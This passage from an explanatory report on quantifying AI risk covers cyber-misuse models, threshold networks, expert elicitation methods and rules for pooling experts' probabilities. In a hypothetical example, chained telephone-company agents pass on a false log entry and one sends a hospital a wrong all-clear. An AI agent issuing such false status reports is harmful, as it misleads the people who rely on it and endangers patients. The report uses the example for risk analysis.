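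Murray and colleagues note one connection that their model leaves out, which is that more attackers may try when attacks are more likely to succeed. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 100 attempts a year that succeed 1% of the time, and one with 300 that succeed 3% of the time. The expected number of successes a year is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only 200 × 0.02 = 4.

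The curves show how uncertain the experts are about average annual damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues have in mind claims such as being 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. This doesn't mean that damage will exceed $1 billion in nine years out of ten. If there is a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster and no other damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there is none. Murray and colleagues say that leaving out this variation probably understates the total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

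They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. This seriously limits its use for studying cascades. If a cyberattack hit a telephone company, the patients who couldn't call an ambulance would be counted only in the figure for harm per success, and an expert on cyberattacks may not know how much to add for them. Analysts could calculate that harm separately with a dependency matrix or a simulation, but nothing in the four factors would remind them to.

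### Nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete test of the six steps. It contains nine models, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. It measures harm as economic damage in dollars, so deaths and psychological harm count only if someone converts them into money.

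The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to give estimates, and nine accepted. They worked on one model of a ransomware attack on a smaller company. The model had ten factors that depended on AI, and each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence and a reason. After a group discussion, the experts did a second round. The process takes weeks or months, even though the researchers saved some work by leaving out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

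Doing the same for nine models would require hundreds of estimates from each expert, so the researchers had language models play the part of experts and produce the estimates. One human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

The risk calculations cover two levels of AI: the best performance on the benchmarks in October 2025, and a hypothetical AI system that could reliably do every task in them.

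- In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time increased the risk above the baseline.
- The hypothetical system increased it a good deal further.
- Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.
- No single factor explained the increase. Depending on the scenario, AI led to more attackers, more attempts, a higher rate of success or more damage per attack.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert estimated the number of AI-assisted attackers at only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it.

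These results depend on a long series of inferences. The benchmark scores are measurements, and much of the baseline comes from records kept by governments, police and security companies. The steps between them are judgements about what a model that can solve a certain puzzle could do in a real attack, how many more people would then attack, and how much more they would steal. The benchmarks also don't test some relevant skills, such as deceiving people, so experts had to guess at that ability from performance on technical tasks.

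There is a little evidence that review can catch errors in the baseline. Before sending twelve probabilities to an expert reviewer, the researchers secretly changed three of them and their stated reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting a wrong probability is easier than working out the correct value.

Murray and colleagues don't recommend using the exact numbers from the cyber study for decisions. That seems right, and it means regulators can't compare the numbers with a limit, which is what they would most like to do. The models can support more modest conclusions. If two experts' totals differ tenfold, the model shows which factor is responsible, and researchers can look for evidence on that factor first. A numerical forecast is also much easier to disprove than a forecast that losses will rise "significantly".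 If a model predicts that AI will multiply losses by ten and recorded losses hardly change, the model needs correcting.

### Asking whether a threshold is crossed

A developer or regulator may not need to know how large a risk is if it knows that the risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues discuss a Bayesian network for determining whether a risk is acceptable. The analyst first states a threshold, then uses the network to judge whether the risk is above it.

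Suppose a regulator allows the telephone company's agent to disrupt hospital care with a probability of at most 0.001 a year. If *f* is the probability that the checks' shared inventory is out of date, the network from the earlier example gives a risk of:

0.03 × [0.42² × f + 0.02² × (1 − f)]

The 0.03 combines the other three probabilities on the path. The risk reaches 0.001 when *f* is about 0.19. An expert who is sure that *f* is below 0.1 can therefore answer the regulator's question without giving an exact figure. In the earlier example, however, *f* was 0.2, so close to 0.19 that a small error would change the answer. The company would do better to inspect the inventory than to ask more experts about it.

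| | Assessment by aspects | Six-step calculation | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The properties of an AI system | A few scenarios and a baseline without AI | A limit on a stated harm |
| Main assumption | The list of aspects leads assessors to the worst paths | The scenarios represent the wider risk, and benchmarks are a guide to real ability | The arrows and probabilities are accurate enough near the limit |
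| Data needed | A written scenario and two bands for each path | Historical rates, benchmark scores and dozens of estimates per expert | A probability for every combination of each node's parents |
| Output | Risk levels from 0 to 9 | A distribution of expected annual harm | Whether the risk is above the limit |

The methods overlap. The six-step calculation also uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates, and an assessor using bands can draw such a network for a group of related paths. A company could use the aspects to find scenarios, then apply the six-step calculation to the few that matter most.

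The output also has to measure the same thing as the legal limit. California's SB 53 sets its limit for a single incident, while the six-step calculation gives a total for the year. Ten thousand attacks that each cost $100,000 add up to $1 billion, but none is a catastrophe under the law. A $1.1 billion attack that happens once every twenty years could be one, even though it adds only $55 million a year to the expected damage.

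### Failures that pass between agents

These methods mostly assess one AI system at a time. Wisakanto and colleagues think the most important improvement would be a way to model correlated failures across several systems. This problem will grow as companies let agents hand work to one another.

Suppose the telephone company now has three agents. The first keeps the maintenance log, the second changes network settings, and the third sends status reports to hospitals. The first agent wrongly records that a damaged mast is working again. The second relies on the log and moves a district's calls to that mast, which cuts the district off. The third reads the same log and tells the district's hospital that service is normal, so the hospital doesn't switch on its emergency radios.

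If the first agent had crashed, the others would have received no entry and might have stopped. But a wrong entry in the right format looks the same to them as a correct one, so they accept it. The error also does more damage at each stage. It starts as a false log entry, then causes an outage, and finally disables the hospital's backup plan.

The obvious remedy is for each agent to check what it receives, but if the agents run on the same model, they have the same weakness as the two checks that shared an inventory. Suppose that each of three agents in a chain misses one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, one in a thousand gets past all three. Now suppose that 5% of errors are of a kind the underlying model never recognises, and that each agent independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each agent still misses one error in ten overall:

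0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.1

But the proportion that gets past all three is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

That is fifty times as many. Adding a hundred more agents of the same kind would not bring it below 5%, but a different kind of check, such as an automatic test call through the mast, could.

There can also be gaps in responsibility between the agents. The maintenance manager may check that the log is complete, the network manager that the settings match the log, and the communications manager that the reports go out on time. All three would find nothing wrong, because nobody is responsible for checking that people in the district can make calls. Assessing each agent separately would leave the same gap. To find it, the company could deliberately add errors to a copy of the maintenance log and count how many lead to a false report at the hospital.

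## Asking experts for probabilities

The telephone company can measure some links in its event tree, for example by adding errors to a copy of its inventory and counting how often the checks fail. For others, it has to ask people who know the agent, the network or the hospital. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for asking them, in which the experts also state how uncertain they are.

### Can an unprecedented event have a probability?

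Some critics think the answers are worthless however carefully the analyst asks. They argue that a probability must be based on how often something has happened. If no AI agent has ever caused a long telephone outage that disrupted a hospital, they consider any probability for it meaningless.

The usual reply is that a probability can express a degree of belief, as with Kaplan and Garrick's basket of coupons, so it doesn't need a frequency. An analyst can find an engineer's degree of belief by offering a choice of two bets. One pays a prize if the outage happens, and the other pays the same prize if the engineer draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 20 of them red. An engineer who prefers the bag thinks the outage has a probability below 0.2, and one who has no preference thinks it is 0.2. This gives the number a clear meaning but doesn't make it accurate, because someone who knows nothing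 about telephone networks can also choose between the bets.

The critics are also only partly right that there are no frequencies. Nobody has seen the whole path from the agent to the hospital, but hospitals have lost telephone service before. Even with good records, someone has to judge which past cases are similar enough to count.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, consider another view, that a risk assessment mainly documents how people reached a decision. They accept that accuracy is the wrong test if that is the assessment's only purpose. But a company that uses the figure to decide whether to buy another safeguard is treating it as a description of the world, and should judge it by its accuracy. They also point out that some safety standards require failure rates so low that no test could demonstrate them. An expert who signs off on such a rate is in practice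 endorsing the design and the process behind it. The same could be true of an expert who approves the figure of 0.0003 a year for the telephone example, since nobody will run the agent long enough to check a rate of about once in 3,300 years.

### When one number is not enough

A more serious objection is that under deep uncertainty, when experts don't know or can't agree on how a system works, a single probability doesn't show how little knowledge supports it.

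Suppose two engineers say that a harmful change that gets past the checks has a 0.2 probability of causing a long outage. The experienced engineer has seen 50 such changes, 10 of which caused long outages. The new engineer has seen none, and holds the belief about as firmly as someone who had seen five changes and one long outage. If the next change causes a long outage, the experienced engineer should raise the estimate to 11/51, or 0.22, while the new engineer should raise it to 2/6, or 0.33. The company can't tell from the original answers whose estimate should change more.

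Both engineers could give a range instead. The experienced engineer might say 0.1 to 0.3 and the new engineer 0.02 to 0.6. A range can also describe which bets someone would accept. The new engineer might pay up to 2 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the outage happens, sell it for 60 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between.

Even a range this wide can be useful. If the two checks fail independently, the yearly risk to hospital care is 0.0015 times the probability the engineers are estimating. At the top of the new engineer's range, the risk is 0.0009, which is below a limit of 0.001. If the checks share an outdated inventory, the same range gives a risk from about 0.0001 to 0.0032. That could be above or below the limit, so the company needs to know more.

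The likelihood bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use are ranges with fixed ends. A rough limit is usually easier to defend than a rough point, although an expert who can't justify 0.2 may also struggle to justify limits of 0.02 and 0.6. Replacing the numbers with words would be worse. According to the research that Rae and Alexander review, people interpret phrases such as "medium likelihood" so differently that two experts who choose the same phrase probably don't mean the same thing.

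### Rewriting a vague question

The company might begin by asking, "How likely is the agent to cause a serious outage?" An engineer could answer 1% and a hospital manager 60% without disagreeing, if the engineer is thinking of a national outage this month and the manager is thinking of an outage in one district within the next ten years.

A better version defines the event and sets a time limit: "What is the probability that, during 2027, a change issued by the agent leaves at least 10,000 customers unable to make calls for more than 24 hours in a row?" Anyone could use the company's records to check whether this happened. But the answer combines several links: whether the agent issues a harmful change, whether the checks miss it, and how the change affects the network.

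To ask about the last link alone, the company has to add a condition: "Suppose that the agent issues a harmful change during 2027 and both checks miss it. What is the probability that at least 10,000 customers are then unable to make calls for more than 24 hours in a row?" It also has to define "harmful" without mentioning outages, for example as any change that breaks its written network rules. Otherwise, the answer will be close to 1 by definition.

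This question is clear, but nobody is likely to learn the answer. With the numbers in the example, a harmful change gets past both checks about once in 330 years. A version that someone could check would ask about a planned trial:

"In March 2027, the company will take 20 changes that break its network rules but passed both checks. It will run each one on a test copy of the region's network, with the usual night staff making repairs. In how many of the 20 runs will at least 10,000 simulated customers be unable to make calls for more than 24 hours?"

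The test copy may behave differently from the real network, so the result would only be evidence about the link. Still, the company would know by April whose answer was closest.

Each expert then gives the lowest and highest plausible numbers, a best guess, a level of confidence that the range contains the true answer, and a reason. The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency to start from one number and adjust it too little. Someone who estimates the death rate for driving a car and then for riding a motorbike will probably give two figures that are too close together. Rae and Alexander recommend asking for the upper and lower limits first, because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to stay too near it.

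With the level of confidence, the analyst can put everyone's ranges on the same footing. If *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values, *b* is the best guess and *c* is the confidence in percent, a rough 90% range is:

lower limit = b − (b − l) × 90 / c

upper limit = b + (u − b) × 90 / c

Suppose an expert gives a low estimate of 2, a high estimate of 10 and a best guess of 4, and is 60% confident that the true value lies between 2 and 10. The formula widens this to a 90% range of 1 to 13. It assumes that the range grows in proportion to the confidence, which is only an approximation.

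The reason an expert gives helps the analyst find misreadings. If an expert answers 15 because "nobody is there at night", they have missed the part about the night staff. Rae and Alexander warn that experts give too much weight to whatever the background material covers in most detail. Ten pages on the agent and one paragraph on the repair crews would lead them to think mostly about the agent, so it may be better to let them look for information themselves.

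### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names. The experts can revise their answers, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The experts never need to meet, so hundreds can take part.

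The IDEA protocol, which Murray and colleagues used with their nine cybersecurity experts, takes its name from its four steps.

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a range, a best guess and reasons.
2. Discuss. The facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts talk about why they differ. They look for evidence that others have missed and for different readings of the question, and they don't have to agree.
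3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. Aggregate. The analyst combines these answers with a formula.

In the Sheffield framework, or SHELF, the experts agree on an answer instead of having a formula combine their judgements. They first review a file of evidence and privately write down a plausible range. Next, each gives a median, a value that the true answer is equally likely to be above or below, and then splits each half in the same way. The facilitator shows the group the resulting probability curves and leads a discussion. The experts then agree on one curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after listening to them, though nobody has to adopt it as their own opinion. The facilitator checks this curve by stating what it implies, such as a 5% chance of more than 12 long outages in the 20 runs, and the group adjusts it if that seems wrong.

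| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | In writing, through the facilitator | Open, between two private estimates | Open, until the group settles on one curve |
| Anonymity | Names stay hidden throughout | Estimates are anonymous, but people hear who argues for what | First judgements are private, but the group agrees the final curve openly |
| Anchoring | Experts answer alone first, but may later drift towards the group's answers | Limits come before the best guess, but an early speaker can still set the tone | Limits come before the median, but the first curve someone proposes can become the anchor |

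Whether discussion helps depends on whether the person who is right can convince the others. Rae and Alexander contrast estimating a risk with solving a riddle, where everyone recognises the right answer once they hear it. People can't recognise a correct risk estimate in this way, and groups often drift towards the majority or the most confident speaker. Sometimes the wrong answer is more convincing, as in the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. But experts who talk can correct one another's reasoning and share what they know. Rae and Alexander conclude that discussion may be a good idea if the experts exchange information as well as numbers, hear minority views and have time to revise their answers alone.

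IDEA fits this advice best in principle, since its second estimate is private. It would be a sensible choice for the telephone company, which has perhaps eight people who know the systems. SHELF would take more of the facilitator's time but would produce a record of one position and the arguments for it.

### Ranking hazards in pairs

An analyst who only needs to know which hazards to study first can use paired comparison, in which experts look at two hazards at a time and say which is more likely. For *n* hazards there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten hazards make 45 pairs.

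In 2016, researchers tried this in the Øresund region, where a bridge and tunnel connect Copenhagen in Denmark with Malmö in Sweden. Eight people who knew the region's infrastructure, four from each side, compared every pair among nine natural hazards and then every pair among ten operational ones, such as accidents and power cuts. For each pair, they said which hazard was more likely to occur within five years, which was more likely to cause an emergency and which was more likely to cause a disaster. The questionnaire's 243 comparisons took about 45 minutes, or roughly 11 seconds each.

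A computer program then looked for the scores that best fitted everyone's choices. It also checked whether any of the eight participants seemed to be answering at random, and all of them passed. Someone who puts storms above fires, fires above floods and floods above storms has contradicted themselves, and too many such contradictions suggest guessing.

The experts largely agreed that high winds, snowstorms and lightning that cuts off the power were both likely and dangerous. They ranked a solar storm low for likelihood but higher for disaster, and disagreed widely about its exact place. For operational hazards, each expert's own answers about emergencies and disasters made sense, but the answers differed too much between experts to give a reliable group ranking, which the average ranking alone would not have shown.

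The group also ranked a pandemic among the least likely but more serious operational hazards. COVID-19 arrived four years later, and the researchers took this as support for the group's judgement. It supports only the severity ranking, because the pandemic occurred within the five years, but one event can't show that the likelihood ranking was wrong.

The method ranks hazards but doesn't estimate their probabilities. The telephone company could use it to compare the agent with storms, fires and cut cables and learn which to study first, but the top-ranked hazard could still be very unlikely. The company therefore couldn't use the scores as probabilities in its event tree.

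### 272 experts on 24 risks

The largest exercise of this kind for AI is a Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 categories of risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025.

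The team recruited experts through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each expert needed two years of relevant work on AI or at least three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited directly or through a recommendation, 163 completed the survey. The team couldn't track response rates for professional networks or the public form. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

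For each category they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios covering the next five years. In one, governments and organisations carry on as they are. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a harm to society such as the global collapse of democracy.

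In the first scenario, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories. The table lists the five categories with the highest average severity.

| Category | Current practice (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
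| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Five categories stayed above 10% with mitigation: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No category fell below 5%.

An expert could count an outcome as catastrophic because of financial losses alone, and $100 billion is a much lower threshold, so 21% is not the chance of a million deaths. The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". One expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm AI adds, and the other experts may have differed on this too. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigation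 scenario short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. If 80 of 100 experts said 5% and the other 20 said 85%, the average would be 21%, with an interval of about 15% to 27%. That is almost the same as the result for weapons and cyberattacks, although no expert would have given an answer near 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, most of all where there is no historical record.

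The number of experts also varied by category, from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, because people rated only the categories they said they knew. Environmental harm is one of the five categories that stayed above 10%.

Some details of the procedure may also have affected the answers. In later rounds, the survey filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved effort but may have anchored people to what they had said first. The experts could read one another's comments in full, but an AI-written summary appeared above the comments, and busy participants may have read only the summary.

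A heading on MIT's web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that the 18 categories "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, though the text below it attributes the figure to the experts. The paper more carefully describes the numbers as a summary of what experts believe rather than calibrated frequencies. It also notes that small changes to the severity scale could move some categories across the 10% line.

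### Why the 24 figures can't be added

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the categories into one probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, because they didn't ask about the joint probability and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

Suppose each of the 18 categories had a probability of exactly 10%. Adding them gives 180%, which can't be a probability. If the catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

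1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

If they always happened together, it would be only 10%. The same 18 answers fit both figures.

The categories also overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, as the paper acknowledges. Other categories are more like causes than separate disasters. For example, competition between developers could lead one of them to release an unsafe system, which criminals then use for a cyberattack. That single path to one catastrophe could raise the figures for three categories.

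A study of cascades would have had to ask about the connections:

- If one catastrophe happens, how likely is another, and how likely would it be otherwise?
- Which sector fails first, which fail next, and how long does each step take?
- What single fault could start several failures at once?
- At which step could someone stop the chain, and how likely are they to do it?

Even one such question can narrow the answer. Suppose experts give a catastrophic cyberattack a probability of 20%, an economic collapse 10%, and a collapse 30% if the attack happens. The probability of both is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the probability of at least one is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.24. The probability of a collapse if there is no attack is (0.1 − 0.06)/0.8 = 0.05, so a collapse is six times as likely with an attack as without one.

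But asking this about every ordered pair of 24 categories would take 24 × 23 = 552 questions for each scenario, and chains of three would add more. The survey was already long, and Saeri and colleagues say that dividing the categories more finely would have overburdened the participants. A cascade study would have to choose a few paths first, perhaps from a causal map.

The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, and found information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that AI failures in national security "could trigger cascading geopolitical consequences". But nobody estimated how the failure of one sector would affect another. The sectors were also broad. "Information" covers telecommunications, publishing and film, so a telephone company and a film studio share a single rating.

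### Who counts as an expert

All the requirements for joining the MIT and Queensland panel concerned work on AI. Members could rate the vulnerability of the health and finance sectors without having to know how a hospital or a bank copes with a failure. Sellevåg's rule for dependency matrices, by contrast, was that the operators of each service should estimate its losses.

Rae and Alexander distinguish two meanings of "expert": someone whose opinion carries extra weight because of their qualifications, and someone who makes unusually accurate forecasts. Analysts usually choose people by their qualifications and hope that the forecasts will be accurate. An expert's forecasts might be accurate because the expert has information that others lack, understands how the system works, or is good at forecasting in general.

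| Person | Likely advantage | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Knows how similar models fail | Doesn't know what a bad setting does to a network |
| Network engineer | Understands how faults spread through the network | Has little experience of the new agent |
| Hospital manager | Knows the backup plans and how staff use them | Can't judge how long the outage will last |
| Experienced forecaster | Is used to expressing uncertainty in numbers | Knows none of the systems in detail |

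Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement may deserve special standing only where the causes are local and well understood. A network engineer's view of how a bad setting spreads could meet this condition, but nobody's view of how a new agent will behave in its first year does. Even in familiar areas, experts may be only slightly better than other people. In one experiment, insurance underwriters did only marginally better than lay participants at judging causes of death in the population, a task close to their daily work. People need feedback to become good at estimating, and those who predict rare disasters hardly ever get any. When experts predict events with too few past cases to learn from, they tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate, possibly because they overrate the information they have.

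Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought general forecasters wouldn't know enough to tell 24 technical categories apart. They accept that this choice has a drawback. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. It would help to score the experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the study didn't include any.

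The telephone company could ask the person who knows each link best to estimate it. The AI researcher would estimate how often the agent issues harmful changes, the engineer how often such changes cause long outages, and the hospital manager what happens next. Rae and Alexander report mixed evidence on whether dividing a question this way improves the answer. Dividing it lets specialists work on what they know, and some of their errors may cancel out. But if the analyst divides the question wrongly, the specialists can't easily correct the mistake, even though their knowledge of how the parts of the system interact may be their most useful contribution.

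Nobody is an expert on how one link connects to the next. When the AI researcher estimates the rate of harmful changes, they may be thinking of obvious mistakes, while the engineer imagines subtle ones that get past both checks. Their estimates then couldn't be combined, so the two should look at the same examples before estimating, preferably changes that the agent proposed in testing and both checks approved. The engineer and the hospital manager have a similar problem, since an outage of "more than a day" could mean 25 hours to one of them and a week to the other.

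## Combining judgements that disagree

The telephone company asks three experts for the probability that both checks miss a harmful change. The developer of the checks says 0.004, a network engineer says 0.04 and an outside tester says 0.4. They have discussed the question and agree on what it means, but none of them will change their estimate. The company's event tree needs one number, so the analyst has to pool the answers. Pooling means combining them by a stated rule, and here the choice of rule makes a large difference to the result.

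### Three pooling rules

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, also known as linear pooling:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pooling, uses odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the tester's 0.4 becomes 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The analyst multiplies the experts' odds, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability:

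o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

p = o / (1 + o)

The median is the middle answer, or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of experts is even. The other links on the path to the hospital have a combined probability of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, which gives these results:

| Rule | Both checks miss | Yearly risk to hospital care |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.148 | 0.0044 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.046 | 0.0014 |
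| Median | 0.04 | 0.0012 |

If a regulator allowed a risk of 0.002 a year, the agent would fail under the arithmetic mean and pass under the other two rules.

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answer. The tester's 0.4 makes up 90% of the total, and if the developer said 0.00004 instead of 0.004, the mean would fall only from 0.148 to 0.147. The geometric mean would fall from 0.046 to 0.010. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this as a strength of logarithmic pooling, because it gives weight to experts' low probabilities. That helps if the developer has good evidence, but it is dangerous if the developer is overconfident. An answer of exactly 0 would make the geometric mean 0 whatever the others said. The median protects against a single wild answer, but also ignores a tester who is the only one to have noticed a real problem.

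*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, the probability is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which is too low. The case for the arithmetic mean is weaker when both experts are reading the same evidence imperfectly, since the truth may then lie between their answers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that logarithmic pooling typically does better on real-world data. But such comparisons need questions with known answers, and there are very few of these about rare failures of new systems.

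Both means have weighted versions, with weights that add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

If the tester gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.211 and the geometric mean to 0.085. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) warn that if each expert gets more weight on the outcomes they know best, the results may not be probabilities. Suppose an engineer gives no outage, a short outage and a long outage probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a hospital manager gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If the engineer has 80% of the weight for "no outage" and the manager has 80% for "long outage", the pooled figures are 0.42, 0.4 and 0.42, which add up to 1.24. Weights can vary between separate links on a path without this problem, because the links' probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

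### What each rule preserves

Logarithmic pooling can change a probability that the experts agree on. Suppose two engineers both give a 0.5 chance that a harmful change causes no outage. One gives a short outage 0.4 and a long one 0.1, and the other gives a short outage 0.1 and a long one 0.4. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes, which gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and then scales these up to add to 1. This raises the probability of no outage to 0.56. If the analyst had asked only whether there would be an outage, it would have stayed at 0.5. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, demonstrate the same effect with two people who agree on the chance of rain but not on how heavy it would be.

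The arithmetic mean avoids this problem because the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the experts give to that event. This is called the marginalisation property. But the arithmetic mean can give inconsistent results when new evidence arrives. Suppose one engineer thinks the checks' inventory is out of date with probability 0.2 and another says 0.8. The first check then misses a test change. The probability of a miss is 0.4 if the inventory is out of date and 0.1 if it isn't. The analyst can pool the two opinions and then update with Bayes' theorem, or let each engineer update and then pool, and the two orders give different results.

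| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A rule is externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether evidence is taken into account before or after the judgements are combined. Dietrich and List point out that the arithmetic and geometric means can both be manipulated. Because the arithmetic mean is not externally Bayesian, someone can change the result by choosing when to reveal a piece of evidence. With the geometric mean, someone can change it by splitting one of the outcomes on the list.

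Elkin and Pettigrew explain why no reasonable formula has both properties when there are three or more outcomes. If a rule keeps every probability on which the experts agree, and bases each event's pooled probability only on their probabilities for that event, it must be a weighted or unweighted arithmetic mean. The only arithmetic mean that is always externally Bayesian gives all the weight to one expert. The median is an exception only because its probabilities may not add up to 1. For example, if three experts give three outcomes probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the median for each outcome is 0.4, and the total is 1.2.

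Neither property is clearly essential. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) criticises marginalisation with the example of a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A professor who thinks Nixon is probably an extraterrestrial is a poor guide to his residence too, but a rule that uses only the answers about residence ignores this information.

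Elkin and Pettigrew also question whether the experts' weights should stay the same after new evidence. The apparent inconsistency disappears if experts who predicted the evidence better gain weight. In the inventory example, the engineer who suspected a fault gave the missed test change a probability of 0.34, and the other gave it 0.16. If the analyst multiplies their equal weights by these probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1, the new weights are 0.68 and 0.32. The arithmetic mean of the updated opinions is then 0.80, the same result as pooling before updating.

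A more general objection is that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so it needn't behave like one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes this objection to the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek. For the telephone company, a record of the separate answers probably matters more than the choice between rules, because it would let a reader try a different rule.

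### Weights from seed questions

The Classical Model weights experts by how well each one answers a set of seed questions. The company could weight its experts by seniority instead, but seniority is a poor indicator of accuracy. Cooke (2016) sets out the model's formulas in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. They combine statistical accuracy (how well an expert's probabilities fit the true answers) with information (how narrow the expert's ranges are).

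For each seed question, the expert gives a low value, a median and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of falling above the high one. A question might be, "Of the 1,000 faulty settings in last month's test, how many did the first check miss?" The three values create four intervals, which should contain the true answer with these probabilities:

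p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts how often the true answers actually fell into each interval, writes the shares as *s*, and measures how far they are from *p*:

I(s | p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

This number is zero when the shares match exactly. If an expert's probabilities are right, 2*N* times this number, where *N* is the number of questions, roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance.

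Suppose a cautious expert and a bold expert each answer 20 questions. The cautious expert's intervals contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true answers, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, which gives a score of about 0.62. The bold expert's intervals contain 4, 6, 6 and 4, which gives a score of about 0.006 because eight true answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only two.

The information score compares the expert's probabilities with a flat distribution over a range that is the same for every expert. The analyst makes this range wide enough to hold all the experts' values and the true answer, and adds a margin at each end. If *r*ᵢ is the share of the range that interval *i* covers, the information score for one question is:

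Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

On a range from 0 to 100, a cautious expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 scores 0.56. A bold expert who answers 30, 40 and 50 scores 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over all the questions and multiplies the average by the accuracy score to get the expert's weight:

weight = statistical accuracy × information

If these information scores are typical, the cautious expert's weight is 0.62 × 0.56 ≈ 0.35 and the bold expert's is 0.006 × 1.15 ≈ 0.007. After rescaling, the cautious expert has 98% of the weight. The bold expert's narrower ranges earned twice the information score, but the bold expert's accuracy score was a hundred times lower. Cooke designed the weights so that accuracy dominates and information mainly separates experts who are about equally accurate. The final pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

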